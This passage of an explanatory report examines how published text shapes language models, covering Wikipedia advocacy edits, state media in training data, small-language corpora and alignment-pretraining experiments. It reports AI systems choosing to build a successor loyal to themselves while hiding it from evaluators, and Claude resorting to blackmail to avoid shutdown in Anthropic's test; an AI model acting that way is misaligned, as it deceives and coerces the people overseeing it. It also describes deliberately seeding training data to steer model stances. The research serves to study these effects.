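|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary ("cruelty") | +0.174 | +0.073 |
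| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims ("admirable") | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now, not years ago | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging ("may", "possibly") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

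Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model picks up a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene. They therefore advise advocates to assert their position. The five features with the largest effects on the small model had weaker effects on the larger one, and three of those effects were no longer distinguishable from zero. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that 100 passages are barely enough to move a model of that size, and the leading commercial models are far larger.

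Brazilek and Dunn's explanation also doesn't fit every feature. In their example of certainty, sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is trapped in a shaft, which is a confident statement about a sensor reading and takes no moral position. Style may account for part of the result. They note that the pro-welfare answers tended to use plainer declarative sentences, while the alternatives made more concessions, so a model trained on confident sentences might favor the pro-welfare answers because of how they sound. They think the effects are large enough to suggest a real change in stance, but recommend a test with better-matched sentences.

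Before any fine-tuning, both models gave the pro-welfare answer the higher probability on 48 of the 50 questions. The small model's score was 0.774, meaning a typical token in the pro-welfare answer was about 2.2 times as probable as one in the alternative. Most of the fine-tuning lowered that score. Training on emotional passages reduced it to 0.656, and training on their unemotional counterparts reduced it to 0.485, so the measured effect of emotion words was mostly a smaller decrease. Only training on moral vocabulary, evaluative claims and severe harm raised the small model's score above its starting point. The larger model's score mostly stayed at or slightly above its own starting point.

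Under Wikipedia's neutrality rules, editors can't state opinions as facts and should prefer nonjudgmental language. An editor can report that a named charity called a practice cruel, but can't call it cruel in the article's own voice. If the wording results hold for pretraining, which nobody has tested, this style is poorly suited to changing a model's stance. It is much better suited to supplying facts. That would be consistent with the MAGIC rankings, in which dated commitments did better than statements of position.

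### How later training wears the effect away

Even if some text shifts a model's stance, the developer's later training may undo the change. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (April 2026) tested this with a much larger amount of text in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They had a language model write about 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports, linking concern for animals with good results and with the character of AI assistants. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these documents and a second copy on a similar number of pro-animal questions and answers. They then trained both models further on ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals.

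They measured compassion with 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management. Another language model marked each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considered the animals' interests and whether it suggested less harmful options.

| Unrelated examples seen afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
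| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points (not significant) |

The documents' advantage was gone after 5,000 examples. The Apertus team used about four million example conversations in post-training, roughly 800 times as many. But a commercial developer that wanted to teach compassion could also use far more documents than Brazilek and Tidmarsh did.

The table doesn't prove that the documents had no lasting effect, because the comparison model had also trained on pro-animal text. That model's score rose by 11 points during training that never mentioned animals, so the test probably rewards skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The two models also trained on different amounts of relevant text, 5.12 million tokens for one and 0.19 million for the other, so the large initial gap may be due more to quantity than to format.

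Other results from the same paper give more support for lasting influence. Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after later instruction training. In a separate experiment, training on example conversations greatly reduced the compassion scores, but reinforcement learning based on an AI system's ratings did not. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also note that such effects were more durable in work by Tice and colleagues, perhaps because that work started from a base model rather than one that was already an assistant.

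The documents contained roughly 200 times as much text as the Wikipedia edits are estimated to contain, they came late in training, and the researchers could write whatever they liked. The volunteers have none of these advantages. Their edits are unlikely to change a finished assistant's general concern for animals, but a fact about a particular company is more likely to survive, since ordinary post-training doesn't train a model to forget it.

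### Whether organised editing is legitimate

Wikipedia's rules allow people with strong views to edit, but its "What Wikipedia is not" policy excludes "advocacy, propaganda, or recruitment of any kind". Under that policy, people who want to promote a cause, even a noncommercial one, should do so elsewhere. An article may still report on a cause objectively. Brazilek and colleagues say the volunteers' edits are factual, follow the policies and have survived the usual editorial review.

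Articles must be accurate and well sourced, but they must also give each aspect of a subject weight in proportion to its treatment in reliable sources. If 200 words of a supermarket's 600-word article concern hens, the article may be unbalanced even if every sentence is true. An article that leaves out well-documented cruelty is unbalanced too, so the same edit could improve one page and distort another. Judging the campaign properly would require comparing each article with the published sources on its subject. The number of edits doesn't measure balance, and neither does their survival, since an edit to a page that few people watch may survive because nobody has looked at it.

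Readers of the LessWrong summary argued about this. One objected that Wikipedia is not supposed to be a propaganda tool. Another cited the site's rule against "meatpuppetry", or recruiting people to sway its decisions. A third replied that the rule concerns packing a dispute with supporters, not inviting newcomers to improve articles. A defender of the campaign pointed to the article on Assured Food Standards, the body behind Britain's Red Tractor food label. The article documents abuse on certified farms, and the defender argued that this information gives readers a more accurate picture.

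That defence works for edits someone would make to help readers, but less well for edits chosen for their effect on AI. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that "several hundred well-placed edits" would strengthen the influence on future models. An editor who follows that advice is choosing pages for reasons unrelated to gaps in the encyclopedia, and is using a reference work for advocacy even if each sentence meets the rules.

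Organisations can also pay to have Wikipedia edited in their favour. Wilmot's *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* describes a January 2026 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism into the London public relations firm Portland Communications. The firm had hired middlemen to alter its clients' pages without disclosing it, which broke the site's terms. One client was AGRA, an African farming organisation. According to U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, the investigation identified a network of 26 accounts controlled by one person. Wikipedia banned the network and, after the exposure, reversed the edits to AGRA's page.

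Secret paid deletions are plainly worse than sourced additions by volunteers, but both would reach a model the same way. If 125 edits were enough to shape commercial models, a food company could hire people to shape them in the opposite direction. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that small edits "punch above their weight" because people hardly notice them.

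If two groups publish opposing essays on the open web, a crawler can collect both. A Wikipedia article has only one current version, so a developer who copies it gets whatever is there that day. The longer a group keeps its wording in place, the more of these copies will include it, so persistence matters more than the number of edits. Wikipedia's own editors have the power to decide which edits persist, but they may not always use it. According to ADL's *Damage Done*, even the work of banned editors remains unreviewed. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, is itself in a dispute over Wikipedia's coverage, so its account is not neutral.

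### An experiment that would settle the matter

The most direct test would be to pretrain models with and without the edits. Researchers could take an open corpus, remove only the volunteers' passages from one copy, and train several models on each version with different random seeds. A third version could replace the passages with text about welfare of the same length by other writers, to separate the effect of the volunteers' framing from the effect of the subject. All the models would then go through the same post-training.

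The researchers would need to test facts, associations and stance separately. They could ask the models what a chain has promised about its eggs, count how often the models mention animals when asked for a general description of the chain, and test stance on farming with questions that use matched vocabulary. The edits would most likely improve answers about obscure facts slightly and cause no detectable change in stance. In case the effect is too small to detect, the researchers could also train models on versions that repeat the edits 10, 100 and 1,000 times to find how much text it takes to produce a visible change.

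Such models would have to be small. A different design could test commercial models without access to their data. The volunteers could list 120 edits they think are justified, each to a different page, then make a random half of them now and postpone the rest until developers have trained new models. Anyone could then ask those models about all 120 pages, with web search switched off. With one question per page, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points between the two halves. The edits would have to be ones that Wikipedia's editors would welcome anyway, and the volunteers should tell those editors about the experiment in advance.

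## State media and small languages: when one source fills much of the data

The strongest evidence that an organised source has shifted models it doesn't control comes from countries where the government controls the press. Such a government can repeat a message across newspapers, apps and official websites for years, and can stop other people from contradicting it. This is a much larger operation than that of the volunteers who edit Wikipedia for animal welfare, who probably wrote about 25,000 tokens.

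*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of how government control of the press affects language models. For the five that concern China, the researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both state-coordinated media.

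| What the researchers did | Main result | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Searched an open training set | 1.64% of Chinese documents matched state-coordinated text | Official text is in the data (descriptive) |
| Had commercial models complete official phrases | They completed 3% to almost 10% | The models have probably seen such text |
| Gave an open model extra pretraining | After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time | Official text changes answers (causal) |
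| Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | People rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons | The language of the question changes the answer (causal), but not why |
| Repeated this with real users' questions | Same pattern | As above |
| Compared 37 countries | Less press freedom went with more favourable answers in the national language | A correlation |

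### Official text in the training data

The open training set was CulturaX, built from Common Crawl. The researchers searched it for Chinese documents that shared many five-word sequences with the official articles, and found 3.1 million. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Among those that mentioned football or the weather, the share was close to the overall rate.

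Most matching pages shared only some passages with official text rather than reprinting a whole article. But two assistants who read a sample of pairs judged that in at least 85.6% of even the weaker matches, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

The researchers say this official text is about 41 times as common as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, a figure they repeat in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The comparison is lopsided because it counts official text wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia itself. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found matches in 0.13% of documents. By that fairer measure, official text was about 12 times as common.

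Outsiders can't inspect commercial training data, so the researchers gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of phrases typical of official text and checked whether the models produced something close to the next ten. The models did so at least as often as they did for common phrases from elsewhere on the Chinese web. The researchers had picked phrases that models were likely to have memorised, so the completion rates don't show how much official text the models trained on. Some of the phrases are also stock slogans, which a model could have learned from a company's website as easily as from a newspaper.

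### What extra training changed

Only one of the six studies altered a model's training data. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics, and a third on other Chinese web pages. They then gave all the versions the same instruction training in English. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

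The version with 6,400 scripted articles won almost 80% of these comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. It would have won about half if the extra text had made no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less often. The win rate measures how often answers became more favourable, but not by how much.

Some answers changed considerably. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said no and called China a democracy. The version trained on unscripted news also said no, but described a hybrid system. The version trained on ordinary web pages still said yes.

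So plain news prose changed a model's stance on a contested question, and the change lasted through instruction training. In Graf and colleagues' experiments on brand preferences, by contrast, plain prose had no measurable effect on the largest model after fine-tuning. One possible reason is that Llama 2's instruction training was in English and the test was in Chinese, so the training may have done little to change what the model had learned from the articles.

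Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, so it had almost certainly seen little or no official Chinese text before the experiment. This made the experiment cleaner, but it probably also made the effect larger than it would be in a commercial model, because there was so little other Chinese text to offset the new articles. In CulturaX, by contrast, the 3.1 million matching documents are mixed with 186 million others. The experiment's articles also came at the end of pretraining, and Waight and colleagues warn that what models see late affects them more strongly. The experiment is good evidence that official news can shift a model, but it doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's or Claude's view of China comes from official news.

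### Different answers in different languages

Commercial models offer a less direct test. A model draws most on text in the language of the question, so official Chinese text should affect its answers in Chinese more than those in English. In the Llama 2 experiment, scripted news had its largest effects in Chinese, as expected, with smaller effects in languages that share some Chinese characters, such as Japanese, and some effect in English.

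The researchers put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that the nine people comparing them couldn't tell which language each was originally in. These judges found GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When AI models did the judging, the figures for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet's answers to 88.2% for Claude Opus's, and each company's larger model showed a larger gap between the two languages than its smaller one.

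The gap has other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English, even without state direction. Developers may also do less post-training in Chinese. But several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, with no clear shift of this kind for Britain or the United States. Patriotism among Chinese writers doesn't easily explain the answers about North Korea, but the slant of official media might.

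To compare countries, the researchers chose languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, such as Vietnamese, Turkmen and Polish, so one government's treatment of the press should affect much of the text in each language. In countries with little press freedom, the models tended to describe the country and its leaders more favourably in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, the descriptions differed little between the two languages or were slightly more critical in the national language.

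The researchers checked whether models answer more favorably in some languages whatever the subject. When they used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared. This strengthens their case, but countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, how much their citizens publish online and how much attention developers pay to their languages, any of which could account for part of the pattern.

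### Newer models show the same pattern

The paper's commercial models were out of date by the time it appeared, so the team repeated three of the studies on models current at publication. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The link with press freedom also held across the 37 countries, according to *Cross-National Audit*.

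A model with only a small gap between languages can still be biased. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China in only 59% of comparisons, because the English answers were already strongly favourable. When the team compared models within each language, V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both. Its developer works under Chinese regulation, which is a more direct form of state control than influence through the press.

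*Memorization Evidence* also reports that newer and larger models completed more of the official phrases. Part of the rise may come from a change in the test, since only the new models were told to continue the text without commentary. Refusals also complicate the results, because the team left out any question that a model declined to answer in either language. This removed almost a quarter of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions in the comparison of Chinese and English.

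Together, these results make it unlikely that the language gap was a quirk of older models. But the team didn't alter any current commercial model's training data, so the causal evidence still comes from small open models.

### How a state comes to supply so much text

The first advantage is volume. For an additional check, the researchers collected web articles from 2012 to 2022. More than 7.2 million of them, or about 1,800 a day, came from Xinhua, China's largest state news agency.

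Other sites copy official text. Only 12% of the CulturaX documents that matched it came from a known government or Chinese news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and one for reading fiction. A developer who blocked every official site would therefore leave most of the official text in the data. Removing duplicates wouldn't necessarily remove it either, because many of these pages mix a few official passages with other material.

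State outlets also tend to be free to read because they depend less on subscriptions, while many independent publishers charge readers or block AI crawlers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects FineWeb, a large open collection of filtered web pages. They extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes both government-controlled outlets and editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

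Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, when independent broadcasters' pages fell several-fold as publishers shut out crawlers. But over the whole period, state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives the controlled outlets' share of all English pages:

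0.36% × 0.39 ≈ 0.14% in 2013

0.19% × 0.93 ≈ 0.18% in 2025

So controlled outlets grew a lot relative to independent broadcasters but very little relative to the English web as a whole. The 93% also depends on labels from 2025, which class the American agency behind Voice of America as controlled. With labels from 2022, the rise was from 33% to 82%.

Censorship may matter more than publishing, because it removes text that would otherwise counterbalance the state's. Suppose uncensored writers would produce 100 pages about a national leader, 60 critical and 40 favourable. If the state adds 20 favourable pages, the two sides are equal. If it also removes 45 of the critical pages, 80% of what remains is favourable. To reach 80% by publishing alone, the state would have to add 200 pages instead of 20.

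The evidence on state media applies only partly to volunteer groups and companies, which can publish text but usually can't delete their opponents' pages. The Llama 2 experiment tested only the addition of official text, so the effect of censorship on models is an inference from how training works. No one has yet separated the effect of censorship from the effect of added text in a commercial model.

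Free access also affects what chatbots retrieve. FDD (2026), an American think tank, notes that chatbots tend to send users to pages they can open, which often means state media. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found that chatbots cited the Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times in Mandarin answers and never cited Sputnik in English ones. In an experiment with four older models, Li and colleagues found that retrieving one country's state media moved answers about disputed territories towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers.

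### Why small languages are more exposed

Figures from Li and colleagues show that state media make up a tiny part of the web in the largest languages but more than 5% of it in some small ones. The last column is the product of their two percentages and gives the controlled outlets' share of all pages in each language.

| Language | Pages from state media of any kind | Pages from controlled outlets |
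|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |

The Uyghur figure covers the outlets of every state, so it is not the Chinese government's share alone. The controlled group includes the American agency that funds Radio Free Asia, which has long published in Uyghur. The figure shows that a few institutions supply a large part of what a model can learn from the Uyghur web.

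For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted official text wherever it appeared. If only about 12% of the matching pages are on official or news sites, counting just those pages would reduce 1.64% to 0.2%. The studies used different collections and lists of sites, so the exact agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that counting by site can miss most of the official text. If other sites copy official Uyghur or Belarusian text at a similar rate, the figures in the table are far too low.

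Editorially independent public broadcasters account for all the state media pages in the table for Māori, Scottish Gaelic and Norwegian Nynorsk, so a high concentration of state media doesn't necessarily mean propaganda. In these languages, one broadcaster could noticeably change how much text is available for training by allowing or blocking crawlers.

Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a great deal, phrase their main ideas consistently, and write in a language that has little training data and few speakers elsewhere. Their smaller study of vaccination schedules suggests that public health authorities can influence models this way too.

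Scarce data can also leave a model with an inaccurate picture of a society, even if nobody is trying to distort it. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer 94 survey questions about values as a citizen of a given country would, in that country's language. They compared its answers with those of real respondents for 21 country-language pairs. Error rates were more than five times as high for the languages with the least online text as for those with the most.

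The amount of online text statistically accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy, compared with 72% for the earlier GPT-4-turbo. This suggests that developers can partly compensate for a shortage of web pages. These are only correlations, though, and both models are now old.

### When a few people write a language's Wikipedia

Wikipedia is an obvious place for a community to add text in its own language. But in a small language, a few people can write much of the encyclopedia, and they may not speak the language well.

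In August 2020, *The Guardian* reported that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia. The Reddit user who exposed the problem counted more than 20,000 articles by the teenager, about a third of the site. Many consisted of English sentences in which the teenager had replaced some words with Scots ones from a dictionary. The teenager had meant to help, and had been editing the site for years before the problem became widely known.

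The Greenlandic Wikipedia had a similar problem with machine translation. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who managed the site, had found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its articles. Many had pasted in the output of translation tools. Wehr deleted most of the articles and eventually asked for the site to be closed. Wikimedia's language committee agreed.

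Neither case included a measurement of the effect on a language model. But a model trained on such pages would learn from a lot of bad Scots or Greenlandic, with little good text to offset it. The errors can also multiply when a translation tool learns from the faulty articles, well-meaning volunteers use it to write more of them, and the next tool learns from those. General quality filters may not help much if their developers can't recognise good writing in the language.

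The same scarcity gives fluent speakers unusual influence. If a language has 30 million words of usable text online, 50 volunteers who each write 500 words a week for a year would add 1.3 million words, or about 4%.

50 × 500 × 52 = 1.3 million words

1.3 million ÷ 31.3 million ≈ 4%

The same 1.3 million words would be less than 0.03% of English Wikipedia alone. That is too little to change what a model learns from English, but a group like this could supply a noticeable part of what the model learns from the group's own language.

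Correcting or deleting bad articles may help as much as writing new ones, since each faulty page makes up a larger share of the data in a small language. Expanding an encyclopedia with machine translation adds errors unless the text is carefully checked, and even a good translation mostly repeats what the model can already learn from the original. Fluent speakers can add more by writing about subjects that have little coverage in any language, such as local history, farming, place names and the way people talk. Publishing some of this outside Wikipedia would also make the language's data less dependent on one site and its administrators.

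Such a group would probably most influence the model's fluency and its knowledge of local subjects. It is likely to influence the model's values less, because large models carry over what they learn from English into other languages, as Grosse and colleagues found. A model's answer in Gaelic about a local festival may depend on a few Gaelic writers, but its answer about euthanasia will still depend much more on English text and the developer's post-training.

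## Writing that describes how AI should behave

Some writers publish in the hope of influencing a model's values, though much other text also shapes those values. They may have the most influence by writing about AI itself. Developers train models to play the part of an AI assistant, and a model first learns how such a character behaves from what people have written about AI. Researchers have tested this by training models on text in which AI systems behave well or badly.

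### Writing for models

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *You Should Write More Online* that much of the value of writing today lies in getting it into language models. On this view, people who stop publishing erase their knowledge, values and preferences from the future. Gwern would pay to have gwern.net in training sets, and also puts source code online with detailed explanations so that models become more useful for Gwern's own work.

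The essay also reports anecdotally that current models sometimes adopt a mentor character called "Gwern" when a conversation turns to what the model is. A fellow writer traces this to Gwern's early essays on GPT-3, written when few other people were asking what it is like to be a language model. If so, it is another case of one person supplying much of the text on a narrow subject.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) has similar aims. In *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, he says he wants to teach models things they don't know and to persuade them, "even a smidgen", because people increasingly take their questions to chatbots. He advises writers to make their work free to read and to cover many subjects. He also suggests being nice to AI systems in case they return the favour, as scholars do when they cite each other, but admits this is conjecture.

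In *Writing For The AIs*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that such persuasion can work. He imagines writing a good argument for atheism. If a model averages everything people have written about religion, one essay will barely change the average. If a very intelligent model reasons through the question itself, the essay will add nothing. Writing for AI would have to work on a model between these two, one that good arguments can sway but that couldn't have come up with them itself. Alexander also expects companies to train models to be neutral on religion, which would make the essay irrelevant in either case.

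This dilemma is a serious problem for arguments but less so for facts. However intelligent a model is, it can't work out the depth of a particular peat bog without data, so a page that records it could remain useful. The averaging half of the dilemma is also weaker on narrow subjects, since an essay on a new local planning rule competes with far fewer texts than one on atheism.

Andrew Richmond gives a different reply in the comments on *Influential Ideas in an AI Era*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He argues that Cowen influences models mainly because he has influenced many people, who then cite and debate his ideas. Together they write far more than he does, and duplicate removal doesn't delete their text because the wording differs. If a 2,000-word essay prompts 500 people to write 400 words each, they produce 100 times as much text as the essay contains.

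Gwern also suggests that early writing could matter more than later writing, because future models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* raises the opposite possibility, that human influence will fade as models rely more on their own reasoning. It concludes that nobody knows which will happen.

### From a joke to five thousand novels

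The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI systems escaping human control. Some critics told the group that publishing such stories could help make them come true. A model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people might learn that AI systems behave this way and do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers or users intend.

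AI Futures Project's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that it would be good news if the critics were right, because developers could simply train a model on a million stories about AI systems behaving well. Alexander, who helped write the reply, meant this as a joke, but Aaron Silverbook then asked for money to do it. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) quotes Alexander's announcement of a $5,000 grant for about five thousand novels.

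In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook guessed that the internet held about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaved in 70% of it. That left 300 million words about good AI. A language model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so it would take about 3,000 books, and roughly $7,000, to double that.

In *Silicon Morality Plays*, he describes producing 5,000 novels that retell existing plots, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion. He supplied the plots because, without them, language models were bad at ending stories at the right point. His team then generated 40,000 shorter stories about an invented, angel-like being that is always good to people. The idea was to tell a model that it was one of these beings, so that it would not draw on what it had learned about "AI".

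### A controlled test

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model had ordinary data. For the second, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth had ordinary data plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

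The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values while hiding this from evaluators. The researchers told each model that it was an AI and recorded how often it chose the misaligned action.

The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with an average of about 2,800 good documents per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

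| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which extended to questions with no matching documents. Adding them also worked better than filtering. One likely reason is that many of these documents show an AI considering the bad option and explaining why it rejects it. A model that has read almost nothing about AI lacks this guidance.

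The 45% for the model trained on ordinary data and the 51% for bad examples are both close to guessing, so the 45% doesn't show that web text had made the model malicious. With two options and both orders tested, a model that ignored the content of the questions would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary data was also the most inclined to favour an answer because of its position. The clearest harm came when the researchers added the bad examples only at the very end of training, which raised the rate to 74%.

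The drop from 45% to 31% is the best evidence here that writing by the public affects this behaviour. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the result can't show which kind of writing was responsible.

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. They also tried adding the good examples later. The last column below gives the results when they told the finished assistants to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

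| When the good examples were added | Tokens added | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 34% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9% | 9% |
| In midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 14% |
| In a final stage of 1 billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 1% | 9% |

Post-training didn't erase the difference. A tenth of the text was about as effective when it came at the very end, which suggests that timing can matter more than quantity.

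However, other models reached similar scores without the added documents. With the same instruction, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. Their training data and post-training were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that ordinary methods can achieve much of the improvement on this test.

Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for realistic tests, and they trained only one model for each condition. The benefit may be narrow, since the good examples hardly changed the models' scores on standard personality traits such as agreeableness. Average scores on general ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

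### How many novels it would take

A novel of 75,000 words is about 100,000 tokens, so the 5 billion tokens of good examples in pretraining are equivalent to 50,000 novels. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same 1% share would take

1% × 15 trillion = 150 billion tokens

150 billion ÷ 100,000 = 1.5 million novels

A thousand novelists who each finished two books a year would need 750 years.

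| Text about AI | Tokens | Equivalent in novels |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples throughout pretraining | 5 billion | 50,000 |
| Good examples added late in training | 500 million | 5,000 |
| Silverbook's retold novels | 881 million | 8,800 |
| 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus | 150 billion | 1.5 million |

Silverbook's 5,000 novels are longer than average, so they count as about 8,800 by this measure. They would still make up only 0.006% of the large corpus, and reaching 1% would take about 170 times as much text.

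A wealthy donor could afford to have AI generate 150 billion tokens, which would cost about $2.6 million at Silverbook's estimated price. Getting the text past a commercial developer's filters would be harder, and a developer that noticed a million new novels about friendly AI could exclude them all.

If the amount of text matters more than its share of the training data, as it seemed to in Graf and colleagues' experiments on brand preferences, 5,000 novels' worth might be enough for a much larger model, even if that is less than 1% of its data. Tice and colleagues leave this open. Their result with 500 million tokens also depended on adding them late in training, and an author who publishes on the web can't choose when a model is trained on the text.

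Tice and colleagues also tested Silverbook's novels by making them nearly 2% of the midtraining data. The novels did much worse than the documents written for the experiment. They suggest this is because the documents resembled the test questions more closely and because many of the words in fiction describe scenery, plot and other characters. The shorter stories about angel-like beings helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was one of these beings.

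Silverbook wrote in *Special Persona Training* that he was "a bit more pessimistic about alignment fiction". Dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than stories. This is discouraging for authors, because few people would want to read a book written that way, let alone discuss it online in their own words.

### A larger model and harder tests

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one version on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, about 3,400 novels' worth, and another on the same amount of their bad examples. A third version skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, without any safety training.

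On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models scored much better. In more realistic tests, the pattern mostly disappeared. On tests of chat behaviour, such as whether the models deceived users or followed OpenAI's rules, the models trained on good and bad examples usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models had to carry out tasks, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

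The benefit from bad examples is surprising. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document make the model more familiar with misbehaviour, so that later training can correct it more easily. Tice and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they included bad examples throughout training. After post-training, that model's misbehaviour rate was 21%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. But when they added the bad examples only late in training, the rate stayed above 40%.

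These results don't support telling people to stop writing about dangerous AI, because such writing made a model worse in some experiments but made no difference or helped in others.

The OpenAI test used fewer documents, all of one kind. It also left out the safety training a real product would have, which might have strengthened or weakened the effect. Even so, it is strong evidence that a good result on multiple-choice questions needn't carry over to an assistant's everyday behaviour.

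### What Anthropic blamed on the internet

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude models and those of other companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In one version, the model reads company emails showing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it can threaten to expose.

Anthropic later wrote on X that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes this statement. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) mentions science fiction in its headline.

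In a more careful technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Most of that training was ordinary chat, with no examples of Claude using software tools to carry out a task. They argue that Claude, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. It had most likely learned this expectation from science fiction.

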